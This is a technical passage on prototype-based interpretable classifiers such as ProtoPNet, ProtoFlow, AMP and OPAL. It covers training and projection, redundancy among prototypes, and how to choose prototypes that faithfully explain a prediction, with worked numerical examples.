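These are metric-learning terms in which prototypes serve as the positives and negatives. Clst applies the d² term of the pairwise contrastive loss to the closest pair of an image region and a prototype of the image's own class. Unlike R₂, it uses the labels. One region close to one of the class's ten prototypes is enough to satisfy it. Neither term keeps the ten prototypes of a class apart, so they can become near copies of one another.

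Sep pushes apart the nearest wrong prototype and the region that matches it. The push is weakest when the two are closest, as in the early Caffe version of the contrastive loss. Sep has no margin, so the push never stops, but the encoder's last layer limits the distances by keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1. The classification loss probably makes up for the weak push at close range. The similarity score changes about 20 times as fast with distance at a distance of 0.1 as at a distance of 1, so a wrong prototype as close as 0.1 strongly affects the cross-entropy.

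### Training stages and projection

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat:

1. They train the encoder and the prototypes together. The weights of the final layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. If a region of a sparrow photograph comes close to a wren prototype, the sparrow's score falls, and the encoder has to learn to separate the two.
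2. They replace each prototype with the nearest region vector from the training images of its class. This is prototype projection. With 30 photographs of sparrows, the search covers 30 × 49 = 1,470 vectors.
3. They keep the encoder and the prototypes fixed and adjust the final layer. A penalty on the weights between prototypes and other classes drives most of them towards zero, so that the network relies less on arguments of the form "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a wren".

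The third stage is meant to remove the reasoning by elimination that Li and colleagues' network depends on. It changes only the weights, so the pictures and the distances stay the same.

Projection has to come after the last change to the encoder. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) point out in *This Looks Better than That* that further training can separate a prototype from its source image, because the encoder then maps the image to a different vector. They also note that early in training, projection can lower accuracy before the effect stabilizes.

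Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged. It assumes that each class has the same number m′ of prototypes and that the final weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others. It also assumes that the region of the input closest to each prototype remains the closest after projection. The other conditions limit how far prototypes can move, and depend on a number δ between 0 and 1:

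- A prototype of the correct class must start within √(1 − δ) of the matching region and move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance to that region.
- A prototype of another class must move by at most θ times its distance to the matching region, minus √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).

Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

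and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. The prediction therefore stays the same if the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart.

For δ = 0.5, prototypes of the correct class can move by up to 22% of their distance to the input, and other prototypes by slightly less than 18%. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is 8.1, so the two highest scores must differ by at least 16.2. No value of δ lowers this requirement below 13.9. Even then, the network must assign the correct species about e^13.9, or a million, times the probability of the runner-up. Chen and colleagues say the theorem covers examples that the network predicted correctly "with some confidence", which considerably understates the condition.

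The bound is also very loose. If the prototypes did not move at all, the network's decisions would stay the same, but the theorem would still require a gap of 13.9. The theorem also does not apply to the first projection, because the weights for other classes are still −0.5 at that point. In practice, one can check whether projection has changed the network's decisions by running the same test images before and after it.

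### Three ways to picture a prototype

A decoder can draw any point in the embedding space, so it places no restrictions on the prototypes, but its pictures are only guaranteed to be approximate. On the training digits, Li and colleagues measured an average squared error of 4.22 per image, or a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range at each pixel. This is good enough to recognize a digit. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes for photographs of natural scenes. The decoder also plays no part in classification, so the network could classify correctly from a prototype that the decoder draws badly.

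A decoded prototype can be hard to interpret even when the image is clear. The decoded car prototypes all had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues conclude that colour was unimportant to the network for recognizing the viewing angle. This is plausible, but a prototype that lies between the embeddings of a red car and a blue car might also decode to an average colour, even if the embeddings contained each car's colour.

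Prototype projection guarantees only that the displayed training image contains a region whose vector is exactly the prototype. An encoder can map many different regions to that same vector, and the user sees only one of them. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) argue in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* that this many-to-one mapping causes much of the mismatch between what people see in a prototype and what the network responds to.

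ProtoFlow uses an invertible encoder called a normalizing flow. Each step of the encoder can be reversed, so a point in the embedding space corresponds to exactly one image, and the network needs no separate decoder to recover that image. One image can still get different embeddings, because this flow adds random noise to its internal vectors. Each prototype is a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a separate width along each axis. The network classifies an image by how probable its embedding is under the distributions of each class. This amounts to measuring distance from each prototype's mean, with differences counting less along axes where the prototype is wide.

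The exact inverse guarantees the right picture for a single point, but a prototype is a whole region. Carmichael and colleagues trained one version of ProtoFlow to give the same class to two altered copies of an image, and another without this requirement. In the first, the prototype means decoded to clear pictures, but most points drawn from the distributions around them decoded to noise. In the second, the means were blurry, but the points around them decoded to realistic images of the right class, and the training images lay closer to the means. A user who judged the two versions by the clarity of their means would therefore have been wrong about which had learned the more meaningful prototypes.

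This result is a problem for projection too, because projection also shows one point and the user has to imagine the region around it. In ProtoFlow she can explore that region by decoding more points from it, but with projection she has to look for other training images that happen to be nearby.

A drawback of invertibility is that the encoder must keep everything in the image, including the background. ProtoFlow could handle only images of up to 64 × 64 pixels because of the pretrained flow it was built on. Its accuracy was 91.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.9% reported for ProtoPNet, but only 59.8% on 102 kinds of flowers and 53.6% on breeds of pets.

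### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) divides case-based reasoning into nearest-neighbour methods, which compare an input with individual training examples, and prototype methods, which compare it with a smaller set of representatives. Davoudi and Komeili (2022), in *Toward Faithful Case-based Reasoning through Learning Prototypes in a Nearest Neighbor-friendly Space*, combine the two by learning prototypes in an embedding space trained with a probabilistic nearest-neighbour rule.

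Wu (2018) describes a rule of this type, neighbourhood component analysis, which turns an image's distances to all other training images into class probabilities. In the usual formula, each training image at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²), and the probability of a class is the total weight of its images. In the bird example, the squared distances of 0.40, 0.08 and 0.80 give weights of 0.33, 0.45 and 0.22. The first two images are sparrows, so the probability of "sparrow" is 78%. Training raises the probability of the correct class.

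Such an embedding space suits explanations by example because the class depends only on distance to the prototypes. No learned weights can make a prototype that resembles a 2 count as evidence about 7s. Davoudi and Komeili report good results for both classification and the accuracy of the explanations.

*A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025) uses the same set of prototypes to classify inputs and to shape the embedding space by separating the classes during training.

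Other successors of ProtoPNet changed the measure of closeness. Willard and colleagues built ProtoPNeXt, a software framework for comparing these networks under equal conditions, because they suspected that some reported improvements came from better tuning. They tested six encoders and gave each version of the network 12 days of computing time to search for good settings. On photographs of birds, cosine similarity did better than Euclidean distance with every encoder. Cosine models with the initial settings beat even the best tuned Euclidean models. Deformable prototypes, whose parts can shift relative to one another, brought little further improvement.

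Snell and colleagues had found the opposite: Euclidean distance clearly outperformed cosine. They suggest this is because the mean of a set of points minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to them, but not the total cosine distance. This reason doesn't apply to ProtoPNeXt, which learns its prototypes during training. Snell and colleagues' formula also has no temperature, which may have mattered. Cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, so with five classes the probability of the correct one could never exceed 1/(1 + 4e^−2), or 65%, however good the match. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that one measure is better in general.

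Replacing the logarithmic score with cosine similarity also changes how evidence adds up. Under cosine similarity, a perfect match scores 1 and a fairly good one perhaps 0.8, whereas under the logarithm a perfect match can score several times as high as a good one. A cosine network's decision is therefore more likely to depend on many moderate similarities, which are harder to convey with a single pair of pictures.

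### Accuracy compared with ordinary networks

The table compares prototype networks with ordinary networks that use the same or a similar encoder. For ProtoPNeXt, it gives the rigid cosine version that did best on a separate validation set.

| Task and encoder | Prototype network | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Li and colleagues | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Viewing angle of cars | Li and colleagues | 93.5% | 94.2% |
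| Cropped birds, VGG-19 | ProtoPNet | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Cropped birds, ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| Cropped birds, DenseNet-161 | ProtoPNet | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Full bird photographs, ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| Full bird photographs, ResNet-34 | ProtoPNeXt | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Full bird photographs, ResNet-50 | ProtoPNet | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| Full bird photographs, ResNet-50 | ProtoPNeXt | 86.4% | 78.7% |

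Accuracy on the digits is weak evidence, because most networks classify nearly all of them correctly. On cropped photographs of birds, the original ProtoPNet lost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy with some encoders and gained up to 2.9 with others. Chen and colleagues raised its accuracy on these photographs to 84.8% by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, but this gives the user 30 prototypes per species.

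ProtoPNeXt's large advantage with ResNet-50 may come partly from pretraining. Willard and colleagues started from an encoder pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, whereas the other encoders were pretrained on ImageNet. The comparison with 78.7% is fair only if the ordinary network had the same pretraining. With ResNet-34, where this question doesn't arise, ProtoPNeXt was still 1.6 points behind. (For the DenseNet and VGG encoders, the paper's tables contradict each other, apparently because two groups of columns were swapped.) Networks without prototypes can also do much better than these baselines. MA-CNN, a specialized one that Chen and colleagues list for comparison, reached 86.5% on full photographs, almost the same as the best ProtoPNeXt model.

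On this evidence, a well-tuned prototype network costs little or no accuracy on birds. Willard and colleagues then checked whether the prototypes could be improved at a similarly low cost. They searched for settings that maximized accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, the average of three measures:

- Sparsity is higher when the network uses fewer prototypes. For ordinary part prototypes, it equals the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes.
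- Consistency is higher when a prototype keeps matching the same part of the bird, such as the head.
- Stability is higher when a little noise in the image does not change the prototype's response.

With ResNet-50, the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, and accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.2%. The network had 253 prototypes for 200 species, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000, so a user could quickly look through all the prototypes of a species. Willard and colleagues acknowledge that their three measures cover only some of the qualities a good prototype should have. For instance, consistency does not depend on which property of the bird's head the encoder measured.

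## Why prototypes become redundant and how training can keep them distinct

ProtoPNet's loss does not keep the ten prototypes of a species apart, so some often end up on the same part of the bird. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) show a species for which six of ten prototypes mark nearly the same wing pattern. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) gives the example of the western grebe, a water bird for which five prototypes all show the neck.

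The network's sum is still correct, but duplicate prototypes give a false impression of how much evidence there is. Suppose five sparrow prototypes are copies of one head prototype, each with a similarity score of 2.40 and a weight of 1. Together they add 12 to the sparrow's score, just as a single prototype with weight 5 would. A user who sees five matching pictures will probably take them for five separate reasons, although all five show the same head match.

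### Measuring redundancy

One way to measure redundancy is to compare the prototype vectors. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) computes the Euclidean distance between every two prototypes of the same species in a ProtoPNet, which makes 45 pairs per species and 9,000 in all. Of these, 63 pairs were identical and 93 were visually similar. In Lin and Wright's example, six prototypes coincide, which makes 15 identical pairs. If every species were like that, there would be about 3,000 identical pairs, so their example seems extreme by this measure. Redundancy also varies between classes. In *Interactive Mars Image Content-Based Search with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), the class "night sky" had at most about four distinct prototypes out of ten, fewer than any other class.

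Another way is to compare where the prototypes match. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, count the grid cells in which the prototypes of a class have their highest responses. For m prototypes in n different cells, their collapse score is

1 − (n − 1)/(m − 1).

It is 0 if every prototype has its own cell and 1 if they all share one. Five prototypes in two cells score 0.75.

Lin and Wright score prototypes using the body-part annotations that come with the bird photographs. Their Diversity score falls when prototypes on the same part cover the same pixels, or when most prototypes crowd onto a few parts. Their Coverage score rises when more prototypes land on an annotated part and more parts have a prototype. ProtoPNet scored 0.152 for Diversity and 0.443 for Coverage, where 1 is the best possible score. PixPNet, a variant that ties prototypes more closely to pixels, had more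 distinct prototypes, with a Diversity of 0.450, but they matched the annotated parts poorly, with a Coverage of 0.250.

Whether two prototypes seem redundant can depend on whether we compare their vectors or the locations they match. If one prototype responds to a wing's colour and another to its stripes, their vectors may be far apart even though both match in the same place. The network then has two pieces of evidence, but a user who sees two boxes around the same wing can't tell that they mark different features.

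### Is neural collapse the cause?

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, call redundancy "a geometric inevitability". They derive it from neural collapse, the late-training pattern in which the embeddings of a class converge on their mean:

1. Training with cross-entropy drives the variation among the local vectors of a class to zero, so every patch of every sparrow photograph ends up with the same vector, μ.
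2. To match these patches as well as possible, all the sparrow prototypes move to μ.
3. The prototypes then span only one direction, however many there are.

The first step does not follow from the evidence on neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured one vector per image, the input to the final linear classifier, but Jia and colleagues apply the result to every vector in the grid. Suppose each sparrow photograph has a head patch with the vector (1, 0) and a wing patch with the vector (0, 1), and the network averages the two. Every photograph then has the embedding (0.5, 0.5), so the collapse is complete even though the head and wing vectors are still far apart.

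ProtoPNet has no such averaged embedding, because its final linear layer receives the 2,000 similarity scores. If neural collapse occurs there, all sparrow photographs get the same 2,000 scores, and ten very different prototypes can satisfy this condition just as ten copies can. The grid vectors come from an earlier layer, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites work that found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) also finds that finer structure within a class can coexist with collapse.

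In *Feature Collapse*, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023) studied local vectors directly, using words instead of image patches. They took 1,200 words from three concepts (vegetables, dairy and meat) and defined 1,000 classes of sentences, each by its own sequence of 15 concepts. The trained network classified all test sentences correctly. It gave nearly the same vector to all words of one concept but kept the three concepts equally far apart, so the local vectors merged by role rather than by class. Some merging is still possible in bird networks. The concepts occurred in many classes, whereas a head marking and a wing marking that both occur only on one species might play the same role, since either identifies the bird.

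The remedy that Jia and colleagues propose also counts against their first step. Their remedy constrains the prototypes, but if all sparrow patches had the same vector, no prototype could match the head better than the wing. Their pictures show separate matches for heads and wings, so either the patch vectors had not collapsed or the extra penalties in the loss kept them apart. The paper does not report how much patch vectors vary within a class, which would help settle the question.

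There are other possible causes. Lin and Wright think that several prototypes settle on the same distinctive feature because nothing in the loss prevents it. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) attribute the collapse to training the encoder and the prototypes on the same loss, which the prototypes can lower early on by moving together. They examined networks trained without labels, which have no labelled classes to collapse. They counted vectors within about 13° of each other as the same. One network, DINO, started with 60,000 prototypes, but only 908 were distinct after training. By the same measure, DINOv2 lost 98% of its prototypes for whole images but only 15.9% of those for patches.

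When Arteaga and colleagues fitted the prototypes separately from the encoder, as the centres of clusters of embeddings, the collapse disappeared. This is better evidence than Jia and colleagues offer for their explanation, because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. ProtoPNet also trains its encoder and prototypes together, but its prototypes belong to classes, so the same explanation may not apply.

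### Prototypes at right angles

One can rule out identical prototypes without knowing what causes them. In Jia and colleagues' network, AMP, the prototypes of each class are orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and every two are at right angles. With the K prototypes u₁, …, u_K of class c as the columns of a matrix U_c, the condition is

U_cᵀU_c = I.

The matrices that satisfy the orthonormality condition form the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary gradient step usually breaks this condition, so the training procedure steps along the manifold and then makes the vectors orthonormal again.

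The score of a patch vector f is its projection energy, the squared length of its projection onto the space that the prototypes span:

E(f, c) = ‖U_cᵀf‖² = Σ_k (u_k·f)².

Each direction u_k also has a nonnegative weight σ_k. Every training step subtracts a small constant from each weight and sets any negative result to zero, so directions that contribute too little to classification disappear. Each class starts with ten directions, but after training, most bird images used three and car images typically used four.

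For a whole image, the network finds the best location for each direction separately:

z_c = Σ_k σ_k max (u_k·f)²,

where the maximum runs over all patches.

Prototypes at right angles can still match the same region. With directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a patch with vector (3, 4) gives responses of 9 and 16. If the image's other patches have much shorter vectors, this patch gives the strongest response for both directions. Jia and colleagues therefore add two penalties, one for responses that spread over a large area and one for overlap between the responses of different directions.

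They justify these penalties by arguing that rotating the prototypes within their space leaves the projection energy unchanged, so classification alone would not favour directions that stand for separate parts. The energy is unchanged for a single patch when the weights are equal, but the score for a whole image can change. For two patches at (1, 0) and (0, 1), directions along the patches give a total of 1 + 1 = 2, while directions rotated by 45° give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Taking the maximum over patches therefore already favours directions that line up with different patches.

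### How well AMP works

With a ResNet-50 encoder, AMP classified 88.4% of cropped bird photographs correctly, compared with 85.1% for an ordinary network and 86.6% for the best earlier prototype network in the comparison. On cars, it reached 92.0%, compared with 88.0% and 90.5%. PMG, a specialized network without prototypes, was slightly better on both, at 89.2% and 93.6%.

The table shows how results on birds changed when Jia and colleagues removed one component at a time. Consistency and stability are the measures described for ProtoPNeXt, and higher is better. OIRR compares how strongly the explanation marks the background with how strongly it marks the object. DAUC measures how much of the class score remains as one deletes the most strongly marked pixels. For both, lower is better.

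| Version | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability | OIRR | DAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0 | 56.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 6.20 |
| Full AMP | 88.4 | 76.8 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 3.45 |
| Without orthonormality | 85.2 | 65.0 | 44.2 | 36.5 | 4.95 |
| Without weights σ | 87.9 | 75.8 | 47.6 | 28.9 | 3.55 |
| Without area penalty | 87.0 | 73.2 | 47.8 | 30.4 | 3.92 |
| Without overlap penalty | 88.1 | 74.6 | 48.6 | 29.1 | 3.60 |

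Removing the orthonormality constraint worsened results the most on every measure, so the constraint helps, but none of those measures tests for redundancy. The most direct evidence that AMP's prototypes are more diverse is that 50 participants rated its explanations above those of ProtoPNet and TesNet for showing distinct regions.

Jia and colleagues also claim better "causal faithfulness". Only DAUC tests this by changing the image. AMP scores 3.45 ± 0.41 on DAUC, where lower is better, and the next-best network scores 3.80 ± 0.45, so the difference is within the reported variation. AMP's lead over ProtoPNet is much larger. Scores from different papers are not comparable. Carretero and colleagues, for example, list ProtoPNet's consistency on the same bird dataset as 28.3 and its stability as 56.7.

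### What a direction looks like

AMP's score is no longer a distance to an example. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that points exactly opposite to a prototype scores as high as one that points the same way. Two patches at right angles to each other can also both score well. For the direction (0.8, −0.6), the patch (1, 0) scores 0.64 and the patch (0, 1) scores 0.36. Doubling the length of a patch vector also quadruples its score.

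To show a direction to a user, Jia and colleagues search the training images of the predicted class for the patch with the highest squared response. They call this the nearest patch, though "most extreme" would be more accurate. ProtoPNet's projection step makes each prototype equal to the vector of the patch it displays. AMP leaves its directions unchanged, because replacing several of them with real patches would generally mean they were no longer at right angles to each other.

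Because the response is squared, the displayed training patch can even lie on the opposite side from the input patch. If the input patch has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction and a training patch has −0.9, their squared responses are 0.64 and 0.81, and the user might see the two side by side as a match. Searching only training patches with the same sign as the input patch would prevent this, but the paper's formula does not include that restriction.

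### Soft penalties

A less drastic remedy is to add a penalty for similar prototypes to the loss. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), a classifier for medical images, uses a typical one, the average of |cos(p_k, p_l)|^q over pairs of prototypes from the same class, where q is a constant. Jia and colleagues argue that cross-entropy overpowers such penalties. With q = 2, this penalty also barely pushes nearly identical prototypes apart, because its slope with respect to the angle θ between them has size sin 2θ, which is 1 at 45° but only 0.17 at 5° and zero when they coincide.

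Other penalties don't have this weakness. Arteaga and colleagues describe one that averages −log d over all prototypes, where d is the distance from a prototype to its nearest neighbour. For a single pair of unit vectors, its slope steepens from about 1.2 at 45° to 11.5 at 5°. They counted 37% of the prototypes as distinct in iBOT, another network trained without labels, and 96% in a variant with this penalty. They warn that too strong a penalty can harm the encoder, but the result shows that a soft penalty can work well, at least without class labels. Jia and colleagues' ablation removes orthonormality, so it does not show whether a good soft penalty would have done as well.

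Lin and Wright pass the encoder's features through ten attention heads, small modules that each weight the image differently, and compare each prototype of a class with the output of its own head. This raised Diversity from ProtoPNet's 0.152 to 0.277, and adding a penalty for matching the background raised it to 0.427. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. They present the heads as an alternative to explicit penalties, but their loss also contains a term that separates the prototypes of different heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the heads alone.

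### Fixed prototypes

OPAL, the network by Carretero and colleagues, uses fixed prototypes instead of learning them. With five prototypes for each of 200 species, it uses a space of 1,000 dimensions and makes each prototype a different coordinate axis. Each species also has an anchor, the sum of its five axes divided by √5. Any two anchors lie √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, almost the same as the 1.418 between species in the regular simplex. Training only has to move each image towards its species' anchor.

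The encoder computes 1,000 responses at each location, one per prototype, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. The network then takes each prototype's highest response over all locations, scales the vector of these maxima to length 1 and chooses the species with the nearest anchor. The dot product with a species' anchor is larger when the evidence is spread over several prototypes. If the part of the vector that belongs to the species has length r, the dot product is r when all five prototypes contribute equally but only r/√5 ≈ 0.45r when only one contributes.

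The softmax was essential for keeping the prototypes apart. Without it, the average collapse score on five datasets was between 72% and 94%, even though the axes were still orthonormal. Adding it reduced the score to between 0.1% and 4.9%. With the softmax, at most one response at a location can exceed 0.5, so two prototypes can't both match the same cell strongly. This experiment is the clearest evidence that orthogonality alone does not separate image regions. However, the score counts two neighbouring cells on the same wing as different, so it may overstate the variety of the evidence.

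OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on birds, compared with 84.2% for an ordinary network with the same encoder, and was the most accurate prototype network on four of the five datasets. With ten prototypes per class, a few began to mark the background, probably because a class has a limited number of distinctive parts. Forcing prototypes apart can therefore make some of them match irrelevant parts of the image instead of repeating one another.

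An axis has no source photograph, so the explanation shows the patch with the highest response in the user's image next to the corresponding patches from other images of the class. The decision depends on the distance to an anchor that represents the whole species.

Gill, Vakilian and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Engineering the Neural Collapse Geometry of Supervised-Contrastive Loss*, also fix vectors in advance, but only one per class. They add copies of these vectors to every training batch of the supervised contrastive loss as extra positives and negatives. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which half of the classes had 10 or 100 times as many images as the others, training without the fixed vectors did not produce a regular simplex. When fixed vectors arranged as a simplex made up about 20% of the batch, the class means matched it almost perfectly. Gill and colleagues prove that when the copies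 far outnumber the images, the loss approaches cross-entropy with a fixed final layer, plus a term that pulls each image towards its class's vector.

This method doesn't keep part prototypes distinct, because it draws all images of a class towards a single point. It does show how freely people can choose the distances between classes. When Gill and colleagues gave all five large classes the same vector, the embeddings of those classes merged too. If someone used the method to place sparrows next to wrens, the small distance between them would reflect that choice and wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned they were similar.

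## Which prototypes determined the output

A network that classifies birds can have 2,000 distinct prototypes, but a user can look at only a few of them, so someone has to choose which ones to show. The prototype nearest to the input may not be the one that affected the output most, because the network's last layer multiplies each similarity score by a learned weight.

### Proximity and contribution

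Suppose prototype A is closer than prototype B to a region of a photograph, but B has a larger weight for "sparrow". With ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity score and ε = 0.0001, their contributions to the total score for "sparrow" are as follows.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

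A display sorted by distance would put A first, although B added more to the score.

Even a prototype's contribution to one class's score may not explain the decision, which depends on the gap between classes. Suppose B also has a weight of 1.2 for "wren", and A has none. B then adds 1.32 to the wren's score, so it widens the sparrow's lead by only 0.33, while A widens it by 1.20. Although B contributes more to the sparrow's score, A contributes more to its lead over the wren. Ranking prototypes by either contribution should give mostly the same order in ProtoPNet, where the final training stage drives most weights for other classes towards zero. The rankings can differ more in networks that learn all their weights freely.

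### Text classifiers that ranked by distance

In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a network that detects propaganda in news sentences by comparing each sentence with 20 prototypes and weighting the distances in a final layer. But to explain a decision, they rank the prototypes by distance alone and show the training sentences closest to the top ones. They call these prototypes the most influential, and describe the explanations as "faithful by design" because the prototypes feed directly into the output. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) also select prototypes by similarity in *Proto-lm*, a text classifier with a weighted final layer.

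Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that both rankings leave out the weights. They presented the paper at a workshop for negative results in language research. Three of the four researchers had written *Proto-lm*, so the paper partly corrects their own work.

They also found a second problem, which is that both networks represent a prototype by the text of the nearest training example, although the prototype's vector is not that example's embedding. In the networks they measured, the distance between the vector and the embedding was above zero for every prototype. A freely learned vector is unlikely to coincide with an example, so the size of this distance matters more than the fact that it is above zero.

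Their correction, Faithful Alignment, has two parts:

- **Faithful Retrieval** ranks prototypes by W_cj M_j, where W_cj is the weight of prototype j for the predicted class c and M_j is the value that the final layer receives for that prototype. It also removes negative weights, to prevent reasoning by elimination.
- **Faithful Projection** replaces each prototype with the nearest training embedding, as ProtoPNet does.

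Koulogeorge and colleagues tested how the correction affects accuracy on five text classification tasks, with up to five language models as encoders. Proto-lm gained 0.72 percentage points on average and ProtoTEx lost 2.94. ProtoPatient, a network for predicting medical diagnoses, gained 0.64. It has one prototype per class and no final weights, so only the projection changes the network.

Some results differed greatly from the averages. More than half of Proto-lm's total gain came from a single combination, the encoder BERT on texts about cancer, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 94.0%. ProtoTEx's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 77.6% to 63.1% with the encoder BART and from 66.7% to 53.0% with BERT. The 53.0% is close to what guessing between two answers would give. Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which is true for ProtoTEx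 only with the two newer encoders.

The correction also seems unsuitable for ProtoTEx as the paper's appendix describes it, because M_j there is the raw distance, which is larger for a worse match. If two prototypes have weight 1 and lie at distances of 0.3 and 2, the rule ranks the farther one first. The ranking is arithmetically correct, but it will mislead a user who takes that prototype as a similar example. Without negative weights, a class's score can also increase only as the input gets farther from prototypes, so the network has to classify by elimination, which the correction was supposed to prevent. Proto-lm avoids the problem by inverting the distances.

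Koulogeorge and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, because they hold that no existing measure suits explanations by example. Xie and colleagues had tried to measure it by setting the weights of the most similar prototypes to zero and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Koulogeorge and colleagues object that this test does not use the displayed text. That is true, but the test can still show whether the nearest prototypes affect the output. Ranking by distance can pick the wrong prototype, and counting how often the nearest prototype differs from the largest contributor would have shown how often this happens.

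### Facts that guarantee a prediction

Ranking prototypes by contribution doesn't determine how many to show. One way to decide is to use an abductive explanation, which is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the prediction, meaning that every input sharing those facts gets the same class. Traditionally, the facts are the values of certain pixels, and verifying the guarantee requires proving that no image with those values gets a different class. This is often too slow for large networks.

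Soria and colleagues proposed Abductive Latent Explanations in November 2025 and published the work at the AAAI conference in 2026. Each explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the network's output, and these facts are distances or similarities between the input's embedding and the prototypes. The guarantee involves only the last few steps of the network, which are simple enough to check without a general-purpose solver.

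In their penguin example, the network has five prototypes. The last column gives each one's effect on the royal penguin's lead over the emperor penguin.

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Effect on royal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 | +80 |
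| Royal crests | 2 | 0 | 15 | +30 |

The royal penguin wins by 68 points. Suppose we tell the user only that the royal beak has the highest similarity, 8. The other similarities could then be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the first three prototypes have similarity 8 and the crests have 0, so its lead is 80 − 80 − 80 − 16 = −96. Knowing the beak's similarity and that it is the highest therefore doesn't guarantee that the royal penguin wins. For example, similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 have the same top prototype but give the emperor penguin 137 points and the royal penguin 115.

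The second-highest similarity is 3, for the emperor's neck patch, so the three remaining similarities can be at most 3. With this fact added, the royal penguin's lead is at least 80 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 14, so two facts are enough to guarantee the prediction. The second fact is evidence for the *emperor* penguin, but it belongs in the explanation because it limits how high the remaining similarities can be. A set of facts that guarantees a prediction can therefore include evidence against it.

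The top-k method, the first of three, adds prototypes from most to least similar until no other class can win. This gives the shortest list that guarantees the prediction without skipping any prototype in the ranking. With more than two classes, the method repeats the worst-case calculation for each class other than the predicted one.

### Bounds from the triangle inequality

The second method uses the distances between the prototypes themselves, which are fixed after training. Let z be the vector of one image patch, and p and q two prototypes. By the triangle inequality,

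d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

The same rule applied to the routes from p to q and from z to p gives

d(p, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(z, q) and d(z, p) ≤ d(z, q) + d(p, q).

Solving both for d(z, q) and combining the results, we get

|d(z, p) − d(p, q)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q).

Knowing a patch's distance to one prototype limits its possible distance to every other prototype. Suppose a patch is 0.1 from a sparrow prototype, which is 1 from a wren prototype. The patch must then be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the wren prototype, so their similarity score is between 0.60 and 0.80. If the patch were 0.8 from the sparrow prototype, its distance to the wren prototype could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, and the score from 0.27 to 3.26. Short guarantees are therefore most likely when patches lie very close to prototypes and the prototypes of different classes lie far apart.

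The third method combines several distances. If a patch is 0.6 from one prototype and 0.8 from another, it lies where two spheres intersect. The method encloses this intersection in a smaller sphere and repeats the step with the next prototype. If the two prototypes are 1 apart, the new sphere has a radius of 0.48, compared with 0.6 for the smaller of the original two. The published formula always puts the new centre on the side of the first prototype that faces the second, even when the patch lies on the far side. In that case, the new sphere does not contain the patch. If the software uses the formula as published, some of the method's guarantees may not hold.

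For both geometric methods, each fact is a pair of one patch and one prototype. The computer adds pairs until they guarantee the prediction, then removes every pair that is not needed for the proof. A different selection might still contain fewer pairs.

Duplicate prototypes affect the methods differently. If five sparrow prototypes are identical, the distance between any two is zero, so the input's distance to one determines its distance to all five. The top-k method, however, has to list all five to count their full contribution.

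### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of facts needed to guarantee a prediction when it was correct and when it was wrong.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Top-k, correct | Top-k, wrong | Triangle pairs, correct | Triangle pairs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
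| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
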